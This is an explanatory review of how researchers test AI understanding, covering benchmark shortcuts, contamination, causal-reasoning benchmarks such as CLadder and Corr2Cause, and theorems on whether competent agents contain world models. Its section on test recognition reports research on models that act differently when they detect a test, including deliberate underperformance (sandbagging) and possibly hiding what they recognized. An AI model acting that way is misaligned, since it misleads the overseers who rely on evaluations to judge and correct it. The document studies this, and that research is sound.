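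An earlier benchmark, *REM* (Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk, 2025), includes a test that can expose one shortcut. *REM* showed models a series of images from a camera moving among simple coloured shapes, and told them how the camera moved between images. In this test, the camera turned in a full circle. Halfway round, the objects had the same arrangement as at the start. Most of them were different, but one or two had an exact double, such as a second red sphere.

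A system would count one red sphere instead of two if it merged the two similar views, or if it reported the largest number visible in any one image. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was right at least 91% of the time when the true count was 0 or 1. When the true count was 2, o3 undercounted 86% of the time in scenes with one doubled object and 90% in scenes with two. Either shortcut would produce this pattern, and a test with no doubled objects would not have revealed it.

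o3 also undercounted objects in single images, where it had nothing to remember. Its low scores on ordinary counting questions may therefore have come partly from poor vision. The test with the rotating camera is better evidence about memory because it doesn't require the model to count a crowd.

Changing only details that should not affect the answer can miss some shortcuts. A robot that always answered "the drawer" would still pass if the tester just painted the kitchen a new colour. Upreti and colleagues also propose changes that should affect the answer. In the robot's test, the tester could let the owner see someone move her knives.

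### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A system can pass a well-designed test if it has already seen the questions. Bean and colleagues point out that this *contamination* can happen even when developers act in good faith, because language models learn from so much text. Seeing part of an answer or a closely related problem can also help a model. In the review, 43% of benchmarks reused material from earlier ones.

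One way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite such a check of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which scores dropped significantly on the new questions. But the new questions must be as hard as the old ones. Upreti and colleagues report that scores fell by at least 15 points on SWE-bench Pro, a newer version of a programming benchmark. It used unpublished tasks, but it also had harder ones and standardized the software around the models, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

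Developers can also tune their systems to a popular benchmark without seeing the answers, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private and having an independent party check both questions and results. Test designers can also generate new questions automatically. If each of the three delays in the adder example can be any whole number of seconds from one to nine, there are 729 versions of the circuit. A system could still have learned a general method for solving adders, but it couldn't rely on remembering when X turned on in one version.

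### Comparing systems fairly with people

About a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with people. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. They would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and report the percentage that a system outperforms.

In *REM*, people had unlimited time and a scratchpad, and could move back and forth through the images. Thompson and colleagues thought this was similar to letting a reasoning model look back at its input as it works. If people had seen each image briefly and only once, they might have done worse for reasons unrelated to understanding space. On a set of 154 questions, people averaged 97.8%, o3 scored 80.1% (about 27 fewer correct answers) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.4% (about one fewer than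 o3).

Comparing a system with the average human score can also make it look better than it is. Suppose half the participants get every question right, while the other half ignore the instructions and score 50%. A system that scores 80% beats the average of 75% but does worse than every participant who followed the instructions.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a test of historical memory allows internet searches, it measures the ability to search. Burnell and colleagues still think researchers should usually test the whole system, including its *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use, because people will use the model with its harness and separating the two is often impractical. But the score then describes the model and harness together. In Thompson's thesis, the same model got very different results with and without an external memory.

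### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that researchers are testing it. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly (*sandbagging*). It might also take a harmful action because a simulation has no real consequences. Its score could therefore be too high or too low.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets more "test" answers than a randomly chosen real exchange, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

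The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues also report that a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where models acted as agents. The two studies used different records and questions, so comparing their scores can't establish how fast recognition improved.

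Some models mention the possibility of a test without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. However, a model that makes no such remark may still have recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) uses a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a property from a network's internal activity, instead of relying on models' remarks. In all six models it studied, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

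Neither method shows that a model would consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested. A direct question can suggest the idea, and a probe may pick up differences in wording that the model itself makes no use of. Style also affected Li and colleagues' results. Every model they checked judged exchanges written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, regardless of the models' own scores. The models might also have hidden what they recognized.

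Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, and the models' behaviour on safety-related tasks changed. These experiments don't show that the models' predictions about pots or beliefs would change too. But a familiar format can reveal what a question is about, even if the model isn't trying to impress its testers. A story about Sally and her marble, for example, is an obvious cue to consider false beliefs. A tester could remove that cue by moving the knives during an ordinary evening and recording what the robot does when its owner reaches for the drawer.

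## Can AI systems tell causes from correlations?

Many questions about causes have a mathematically determined answer, so researchers can generate thousands of written problems and mark them automatically. Most of these tests build on the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

### Pearl's three levels

Suppose that a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same illness. Its doctors gave a new treatment mostly to the severe cases.

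| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) |
| All cases | 50 of 100 recovered (50%) | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) |

*Association* is about which things occur together. Treated patients recovered 50% of the time, which Pearl would write as P(recovery | treated) = 0.5, and untreated patients 70% of the time. *Intervention* is about what would happen if, say, the hospital treated everyone. The probability of recovery would then be P(recovery | do(treated)), which differs from P(recovery | treated) here because severity affected both whom the doctors treated and how likely patients were to recover.

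A *causal graph* represents this with arrows from causes to their effects. In the example, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery. The route from treatment back to severity and on to recovery is a *back-door path*, and it produces a correlation that is not an effect of the treatment. The back-door adjustment formula removes that correlation:

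P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where X is treatment, Y is recovery, Z is severity, and the sum runs over the possible values of Z. In words, take the recovery rate of treated patients at each severity, and weight it by how common that severity is among all patients. Half the patients are mild cases, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 65%. Treating nobody would give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55%. The raw figure of 50% averages the same 90% and 40%, but it gives severe cases a weight of 0.8 because they were 80 of the 100 treated patients.

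The formula works only if Z blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the treatment affects. Suppose instead that the doctors had chosen whom to treat at random and recorded severity a week later. The treatment would then have made many cases severe, and the raw comparison would correctly show that treatment lowered recovery from 70% to 50%. Both stories produce the same table, so nobody could tell from the table alone which is true.

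A *counterfactual* question may concern a single patient, such as whether a woman with a severe case who did not recover after treatment would have recovered without it. Suppose we know for certain that 40% of severe cases recover with treatment and 30% without. If the treatment never harms anyone, everybody who would recover without it also recovers with it, so she would not have recovered untreated. At the other extreme, the 30 in 100 who would recover untreated are all among the 60 for whom the treatment fails, so her chance of recovering untreated would have been 50%. Narrowing the range from 0 to 50% requires a model of how the treatment works in individual patients, including unmeasured background factors.

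### Turning graphs into questions

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions at all three levels, in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that each question starts as a causal graph and a query. A program calculates the answer, and a template turns the problem into a short story that usually gives the graph's arrows and some probabilities. The hospital example could become a CLadder question if it ended by asking whether treatment would raise the chance of recovery.

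A model that has read about smoking and cancer might answer a question about them from memory. CLadder therefore includes some stories in which an unrelated variable replaces a real one, as in "ear shape affects lung tar deposits", and others in which every variable has an invented name, as in "zory affects gwet". *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) gives these examples and reports that CLadder has 10,112 questions, of which 3,792 are counterfactual.

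*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, which works in the opposite direction, from correlations to causes. The model is given the correlations among up to six variables, with names like A and B, and must decide whether a claim about causes necessarily follows. Suppose there are no hidden variables and no effects that happen to cancel out. If B is correlated with both A and C, and A is independent of C, only one graph fits, in which A and C both cause B. The claim "A directly causes B" is therefore valid. If A and C are instead correlated, but become independent once B is known, three graphs fit. A may cause B, which causes C; C may cause B, which causes A; or B may cause both. The same claim is then invalid, because it is true in only one of the three graphs.

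Early scores were poor. Vamosi and Forkert report that in 2023 GPT-4 got 62% of CLadder's questions right, and 70% when its prompt set out the steps of the analysis. Guessing would get 50%. Jin and colleagues scored Corr2Cause with F1 because a model that always answered "invalid" would be right 85% of the time. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls if a model accepts invalid claims or misses valid ones. GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for coin-flipping.

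Training on Corr2Cause raised scores without producing a dependable skill. RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, reached a score of 95 after further training on the benchmark's questions. Its score fell to 68 when the researchers renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X, and to 55 when they reworded the claims. A model can still learn patterns in how the questions are written, even when invented names prevent it from recalling facts about the world.

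### The causal parrots dispute

Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether language models reason about causes. Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that the models performed well on tasks including finding causes and answering counterfactual questions. Jin and colleagues objected that such work treats the model as a store of knowledge, so the results depend on what its training data covered.

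*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general argument, based on a theorem in Pearl's framework which shows that observations cannot settle questions about interventions without causal assumptions. Language models seem to avoid this limit because their training text already contains causal conclusions. Someone could work out from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a model can learn the same fact from an encyclopedia. The paper conjectures that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimized its training error, which would make the model a "causal parrot".

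Proving this would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that they were the best answers for reducing training error. Zečević and colleagues considered both steps close to infeasible, so they tested whether models gave correct answers. One set of 20 questions was about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got them all right, though the researchers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training.

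Their other results are harder to explain as recitation. They also asked about causal chains of invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", mixed with questions about real ones. GPT-4 answered 13 of 15 correctly, and all 15 when the prompt included worked examples. It cannot have read that a Quab causes a Blaong. It may well have learned from text that causes can be chained together, but applying that rule to a new case is more than repeating a fact. This doesn't show that GPT-4 could discover a cause nobody had written about. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) similarly thought that models could answer causal questions from existing knowledge but could not yet satisfactorily discover new causal knowledge.

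Part of the dispute is about what counts as understanding. Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding means learning from physical measurements, and that learning from an article doesn't qualify. This standard depends on how something was learned, and it is demanding, because most people also learned from somebody else that mountaintops are cold.

### What current models score

Models that reason at length before answering have since made large gains on CLadder. In Vamosi and Forkert's tests, published in November 2025, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 94% of association questions, 90% of intervention questions and 72% of counterfactual questions. It scored 85% on ordinary stories, 85% on stories that contradicted common knowledge and 83% on stories with invented words, so its accuracy barely depended on whether the story made sense. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes that language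 models generally do worse on counterfactual questions because training text mostly records what did happen, so they learn much less about what follows from a changed premise. This may be one reason for Qwen3-32B's lower counterfactual score.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues reported higher scores. They used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, answered 94.7% correctly with a medium amount of reasoning and 81.4% without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored between 90% and 94% on each of the three question types they classed as counterfactual. It also scored 95.2% on CLadder's original questions that contradict common knowledge. For comparison, Vamosi and Forkert cite a score of 94.8% for three graduate students on a sample of 100 questions.

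Clarke and colleagues don't think these scores show causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as a question's length, certain phrases in it and whether its first probability was larger than its second. It got 87% right. In the hospital example, a similar shortcut could be to notice that 90% of treated mild cases recover, compared with 80% of untreated ones, and answer that the treatment helps without looking at the severe cases or weighting anything.

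A model could have learned shortcuts like this one from the many copies of CLadder online. Clarke and colleagues found that four open models, one with only 3 billion parameters, scored above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions. They also cite an earlier report that OpenAI's o4-mini had produced text in CLadder's style unprompted.

But the random forest's shortcuts don't explain everything GPT-5.5 got right. On counterfactual questions in which the causes fully determine the outcome, the forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 scored 94%. Not all the strong models seem to have learned the easiest shortcut, either. Some CLadder questions are about groups selected for a common effect of two traits, such as students admitted to an elite college for talent or hard work. Among these students, the less talented tend to be harder-working, although talent doesn't affect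 effort. The correct answer depends only on whether the question is phrased as one trait affecting the other or not affecting it, so the forest got all of these questions right. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, got only 70% of them right even with reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a solver should need. Without the background and the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation were deleted, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. This is good evidence that models can get answers on the benchmark without the information the questions are meant to require, but weaker evidence about how they answer complete questions. The new questions used familiar stories, so a model without the numbers could still make an educated guess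 about whether, say, a treatment helps. The larger fall in accuracy without the probabilities also suggests that the models used them when they had them.

CLadder scores above 90% may not mean much. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found problems in eight, such as missing information or ambiguous wording. If the same share of the whole benchmark were faulty, a perfect reasoner that had to guess on the faulty questions would score about 92%.

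CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names, gives only weak support to Clarke and colleagues. In their test, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning, where guessing would get 50%. But Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, had already got 76% from the older GPT-4o with a prompt that guided it through the analysis, and Dai and colleagues got 70% from Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse at this than both. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered its score. The questions can also be ambiguous. A typical one gives a chain of causes from X to Y and asks whether Y would occur without X, but doesn't say whether anything else could cause Y.

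Reasoning models have also improved on Corr2Cause. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, July 2025) reported F1 scores of 66 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 65 for DeepSeek-R1. Splitting the task into four prompts raised the scores to 84 and 80. Even the simpler prompt used for the first scores laid out a standard method for recovering a graph from correlations, so the results show how well the models followed that method rather than whether they would use it unprompted.

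A harder test has to exclude questions that a solver can answer at a lower level. Dai and colleagues found that 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions their program first generated could be answered that way, for example by comparing raw rates when there was no back-door path. They reduced the share to 38%. Many of their questions also ask for a number, so the solver has to find not just that a treatment helps but, for example, that it raises recovery by 10 percentage points. In May 2026, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 46% over 18 types of question and got 36% on a basic type of counterfactual. It is a small model, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls it "rung collapse" when a model answers an intervention question as if it were about association, and reports that GPT-5.4-nano, another small model, did this more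 often on CLadder than the older GPT-3.5.

Other counterfactual questions have no single correct answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of six models, at 64.6 out of 100. Half of the score depends on whether an answer's text clearly supports its causal links, and half on whether the answer covers points the researchers expected, so the score is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-5.4, which is made by the same company as GPT-5.5, marked the answers.

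### From written problems to action

A written causal problem leaves the solver less to work out, because it names the variables, usually gives the arrows and the relevant probabilities, and makes clear that the question is about causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says such tests measure "execution accuracy", meaning whether a model can carry out an inference when it has the information it needs. A model that gets the hospital problem right can evidently answer that kind of problem correctly, but it may do so by adjustment or by a shortcut.

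An AI system working in the hospital might instead have 200 sets of notes, with severity mentioned in only some of them and no indication of whether a doctor assessed it before or after treatment. It would have to suspect that severity mattered, find out when it was recorded, and realize that answering a request to "summarize which patients did best" might lead somebody to stop using the treatment. None of the scores above measures these steps. Even the format of the questions can affect accuracy. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35% of questions written in mathematical notation, 20% of those written as stories and 16% of those written as computer code, although the underlying causal structures were of the same kind.

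A low score on written problems doesn't show that a system would act badly, either, because a system that can intervene may not need the adjustment formula. If the hospital treated a random half of its next 200 patients, severity would no longer influence who got the treatment, and comparing the raw recovery rates would give a fair estimate of the treatment's effect. Likewise, the household robot can shake the lid of a cold pot instead of calculating the effect, although learning from such experiments is a separate skill. Theorems about when an agent must have learned a causal model to act well concern its choices, not its answers to written questions.

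## Does success at tasks show that an agent has a model of its environment?

A robot can learn to cook rice without anyone giving it a transition function. After enough practice, it may have learned only which action to take in each situation. This is called *model-free* learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended the idea behind it in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model, since a machine that can look at the pot doesn't need to store a description of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, such a robot could not become good at many different tasks without learning how its kitchen works.

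Richens and colleagues point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the same conclusion, shows much less. Under the theorem, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that requirement.

### The theorem

The new theorem is about agents that can be given goals. The simplest goal is to bring about some state now, at the next time step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives, such as fixing a broken machine or finding an engineer.

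The agent's *failure rate*, δ, is a form of regret. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. For any such agent with n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is an estimate that somebody could calculate from the agent's choices alone. The bound holds for every state, action and next state, so the choices fix an approximation of the whole transition function.

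The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random. Real kitchens break some of these assumptions, since a robot can't undo a fire and a new induction hob changes the rules.

### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose that a full pot on high heat has a 30% chance of boiling over each minute the robot waits. A tester can check whether the robot's policy reflects that probability by giving it a goal that covers ten such minutes, with the pot reset after each one. The robot meets the goal if it presses a green button and the pot then boils over at most r times, or if it presses a red button and the pot then boils over more than r times. It can't influence the number of boil-overs, so its choice of button is a bet on whether that number will exceed r.

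When r is 2, "more than two" comes true 62% of the time and "at most two" 38%, so the best choice is red. When r is 3, "at most three" comes true 65% of the time, so the best choice is green. A perfect robot therefore switches from red to green at 3, as it would if the pot's chance of boiling over were anywhere between about 26% and 35%. The tester can thus estimate that chance roughly by asking only which button the robot would press for each r.

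More trials narrow the range but require deeper goals. Each trial adds two steps to the goal, one for taking the action in the right state and one for checking what follows. The button adds one more step, so 25 trials require a goal of depth 51.

The estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. A robot with a failure rate of up to 40% could press green when r is 2, because green's 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, 62%. It would still have to press the right button when r is 1 or 3, where the odds are more lopsided, so the tester would know only that the switch came at 2 or 3. Even a robot with a very high failure rate has to choose correctly when the odds are most lopsided, which is why the theorem applies to any δ below 1.

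### How accurate the model must be

The bound depends on the probability itself, as well as on the depth of the goals and the failure rate.

| True probability, P | Goal depth, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 19,801 | 0 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An error of 0.10 is also the standard error of an estimate made by counting outcomes over 25 trials. The third row shows that even an agent that fails most of the time must be accurate if it achieves a tenth of what is possible on very long goals.

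In the fourth row, however, the pot has a 1% chance of boiling over with the heat turned down, and the guaranteed error is about 0.02. That is twice the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero. In 25 trials, there is a 78% chance that the pot never boils over, so a perfect robot presses green for every r. It would make the same bets at any probability from zero to about 2.7%, so we can't use them to distinguish a 1% chance from none. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon or some regret need only learn the more common transitions. The robot's general competence therefore doesn't show that it has learned the probability of a rare accident, such as a child reaching the knives on the high shelf.

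The bound is also uninformative for goals of depth 1, where n − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no other method of analysing the agent's choices would help, because an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. A robot whose goal is to keep a pot from boiling over in the next minute needs to know only that turning down the heat is safer than waiting. It would make the same choice whether the two risks were 1% and 30% or 98% and 99%. Longer goals reveal more because they compare an unknown probability with a count, such as three in ten, instead of with another unknown probability. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of one-step tasks without having a world model in this sense.

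Richens and colleagues also tried to recover a model from trained agents. Their environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model, although a real environment such as a kitchen has far more than 20 states.

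### Random choices and hidden states

Many AI systems choose actions partly at random, and almost none see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between green and red would win at least half as often as the best bettor, whatever the odds, and the tester would learn nothing from its choices. Below one half, the robot must choose the better bet more often than the other when the odds are lopsided enough, and the tester looks for the point where its more frequent choice changes. The guarantee is weaker for these agents. For a probability of 0.5, 25 trials and a failure rate of zero, it allows an error of about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

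The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. If the robot had no senses but acted at random for long enough, it would eventually carry out all the trials, so the only decision that matters would be which button to press first. To choose well, it would have to know the odds. But the goals refer to what happens in the kitchen, so the robot could win the bet and never find out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could see nothing would not need to know anything about the world. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success. The extension therefore adds little to the case that a real robot with a limited view must have an accurate model, since its goals usually have deadlines and it has to learn from what it can see.

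Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The tester can ask the robot to bet on either a boil-over in one trial or none in several. If the chance of a boil-over is 30%, a perfect robot would choose three trials without a boil-over (34%) over one boil-over, but one boil-over over four trials without any (24%). Those two choices show that the probability is between about 28% and 32%, a narrower range than the earlier bets about ten trials gave. In general, the error from such questions falls in proportion to log n / n, which for large n is faster than 1/√n. This faster rate also means that an agent needs less general competence before its choices reveal a model.

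### When the surroundings change

All these goals belong to one environment with fixed rules. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier asked what an agent must know to pursue a single goal while the environment changes. They represented the changes as interventions, such as curing a disease or masking a measurement. They told the agent which change had occurred but gave it no chance to practise in the changed environment.

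Suppose a doctor learns on one ward that fever and infection occur together, then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. If she believes that infection causes fever, she will stop treating a normal temperature as a sign of health. If she believes that fever causes infection, she will conclude that the patients are cured. Both beliefs would have led to the same diagnoses on the first ward, so only her diagnoses on the second show which she holds.

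Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which makes the best decision under every such change, and under every random mixture of them, must have learned the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its success. As with the buttons, the proof relies on finding the point where a decision flips. Suppose 80% of patients are infected and the doctor must guess, with no other information, whether a patient is infected. If a treatment has cured a randomly chosen fraction, q, of those infected, "infected" remains the better guess until 0.8 × (1 − q) falls below 0.5. An observer who sees the doctor's guess flip at q = 37.5% can calculate that the original rate was 0.5 / (1 − 0.375), or 80%. Applied to enough variables, the same method also recovers the arrows of the graph, including those between variables the agent never observes.

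If the agent has some regret, the recovered probabilities are less accurate and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. When regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. The theorem's exceptions are environments so finely balanced that some variable can change without affecting the average result of any decision.

Coping with new surroundings requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues give the case of two variables that change together within one time step. In the kitchen, these might be steam and a rattling lid. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step. A robot can plan perfectly for any goal with that function alone, without knowing which variable causes the other. If somebody wedged the lid so that it could not rattle, the robot would need to know.

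This earlier theorem has two strong conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment, which rules out treatments but not diagnoses. Richens and Everitt expect that the second condition can be dropped, and that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned part of the graph. Neither theorem shows that any particular kind of training will produce such an agent. If the training data can't show whether fever causes infection or the reverse, no training method can produce a doctor who is guaranteed to do well on the second ward.

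### Predicting an agent from its record

A tester usually has much less evidence than these proofs assume, perhaps only the agent's behaviour with one goal in one set of conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what such evidence reveals about the agent's choices in other conditions. They assumed, in the tester's favour, that the agent always does what is best according to its world model, that this model is right about the effect of each decision in the original conditions, and that the tester has complete data on those effects.

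In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects recovery. It learns that 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B, so it chooses B. Hospital managers then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody healthy blood pressure. Two different world models fit everything the AI has seen but make different predictions about these patients.

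| | Recover with A | Recover with B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, on either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The ambiguity comes from patients whose blood pressure was unhealthy in the original data. Only 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug. All of these recovered with B, and half of them with A. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug corrected their blood pressure. All of them might recover, or none, so the overall recovery rate could be from 40% to 100% with B and from 20% to 80% with A. Because these ranges overlap, either treatment could be the better choice.

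The tester can predict the AI's choices better when the new conditions were already common in the old data. If 90% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the range for B would be 90% to 100% and for A 45% to 55%. The tester could then be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when a tester can rule out a decision in this way. They also show that a tester can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

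This doesn't contradict the other two theorems, which rely on choices that an ordinary record doesn't contain. A tester who could ask the medical AI what it would do for patients on the second drug would have the answer, but a record, however long, of good treatment on the original ward doesn't provide it.

### Succeeding without predicting

If competent agents must have world models, we might expect an AI system that solves a problem to be able to predict what its solution will do. *Acting Without Knowing* (Allen, December 2026) tested this with large multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. In each virtual physics puzzle, the model had to place a tool in a scene to change how the objects moved, and could revise the placement after seeing what happened. The models also had to predict the results of their own placements, and of new ones, in the same puzzles. Most earlier benchmarks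 had tested planning and prediction separately, so they could not show whether a model that succeeded at one also succeeded at the other.

The models sometimes solved the puzzles, but often mispredicted what their own successful actions would do. Their predictions about new actions were also less consistent than people's. Success and prediction matched more closely in some models than in others.

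These results are compatible with the theorems, for two reasons. First, the theorems apply only to agents that do well over many goals. Even the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the proof uses a separate family of bets for each. A model that sometimes solves a puzzle after several attempts has shown far less competence than the theorems require. It may have moved the tool towards whatever worked better last time, which it could do without predicting where the ball would go.

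Second, an agent's policy can encode information that the agent cannot use for anything other than choosing actions. In the example with the buttons, the tester obtained the estimate of 30% only by asking a series of questions and noting where the answers changed. The robot need not have a number for the pot that it could use when speaking. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. In robotics, *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) similarly observes that a control policy may choose a good movement without exposing the expected result, which makes the robot harder to check and correct.

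The significance of "contain" in the theorem's title therefore depends on the account of understanding. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, and so would contain a world model in this sense, just as Block's conversation machine would contain sensible conversation. Freeborn requires that a system itself be able to derive predictions from its model. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the tester derives the predictions. It does establish that nobody can build such a table, or train a network that meets the same conditions, without getting the facts about the environment into it, which is a limit on model-free learning.

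Testers could also use the procedure, because it needs only the agent's choices, not its internal activations. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the same questions recover that model instead of the true transition function. A tester could use them to find out whether a robot still bets as though its owner had the old stove. In Allen's puzzles, a tester could offer a model a choice between two goals whose odds depend on where an object will land, and compare the choice with the model's stated prediction. If the model chose well but stated bad predictions, the fault would lie in its reporting. If its choices were bad too, its successes at the puzzles probably came from trial and error.

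Trial and error is limited when the agent doesn't work out why it failed. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI models controlling robots, examined what GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models did after being told only that an attempt had failed. One task required removing a transparent lid first, and no model did so in any of 36 attempts. In other tasks the cause of failure was easy to see, as when an empty carton buckled under a load, yet the leading models repeated the same choice in about 90% of later attempts. Systems that do this are far from the low regret over many goals that the theorems require, so the theorems don't yet imply that these systems have accurate models of the physical world.

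## Can AI systems work out an unfamiliar environment by exploring it?

Suppose the household robot arrives in a kitchen where nothing is labelled or explained. It can turn knobs, open drawers and wait to see what happens. If its owner rewarded it only for cooked dinners, it might settle on the first routine that worked and never learn what the other knobs do. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called WorldTest, which avoids this problem by separating exploration from scoring.

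### Exploring without a reward

WorldTest has six steps:

1. The tester tells the system what kind of test will follow, such as spotting a change in the rules, but gives no details.
2. The system explores the environment without any reward. It can reset the environment whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The tester makes a new version of the environment and sets a goal there.
4. The system uses what it has learned to decide how to act in the new version.
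5. The system acts.
6. The tester scores only what the system did.

The tester could let the robot explore the kitchen for an hour, then secretly rewire one knob to a different burner and ask the robot to report when something changed. To do this reliably, the robot would have to know what the knob did before. The score depends only on behaviour, so a person, a language model and a planning program can all take the same test, even if they represent the kitchen differently.

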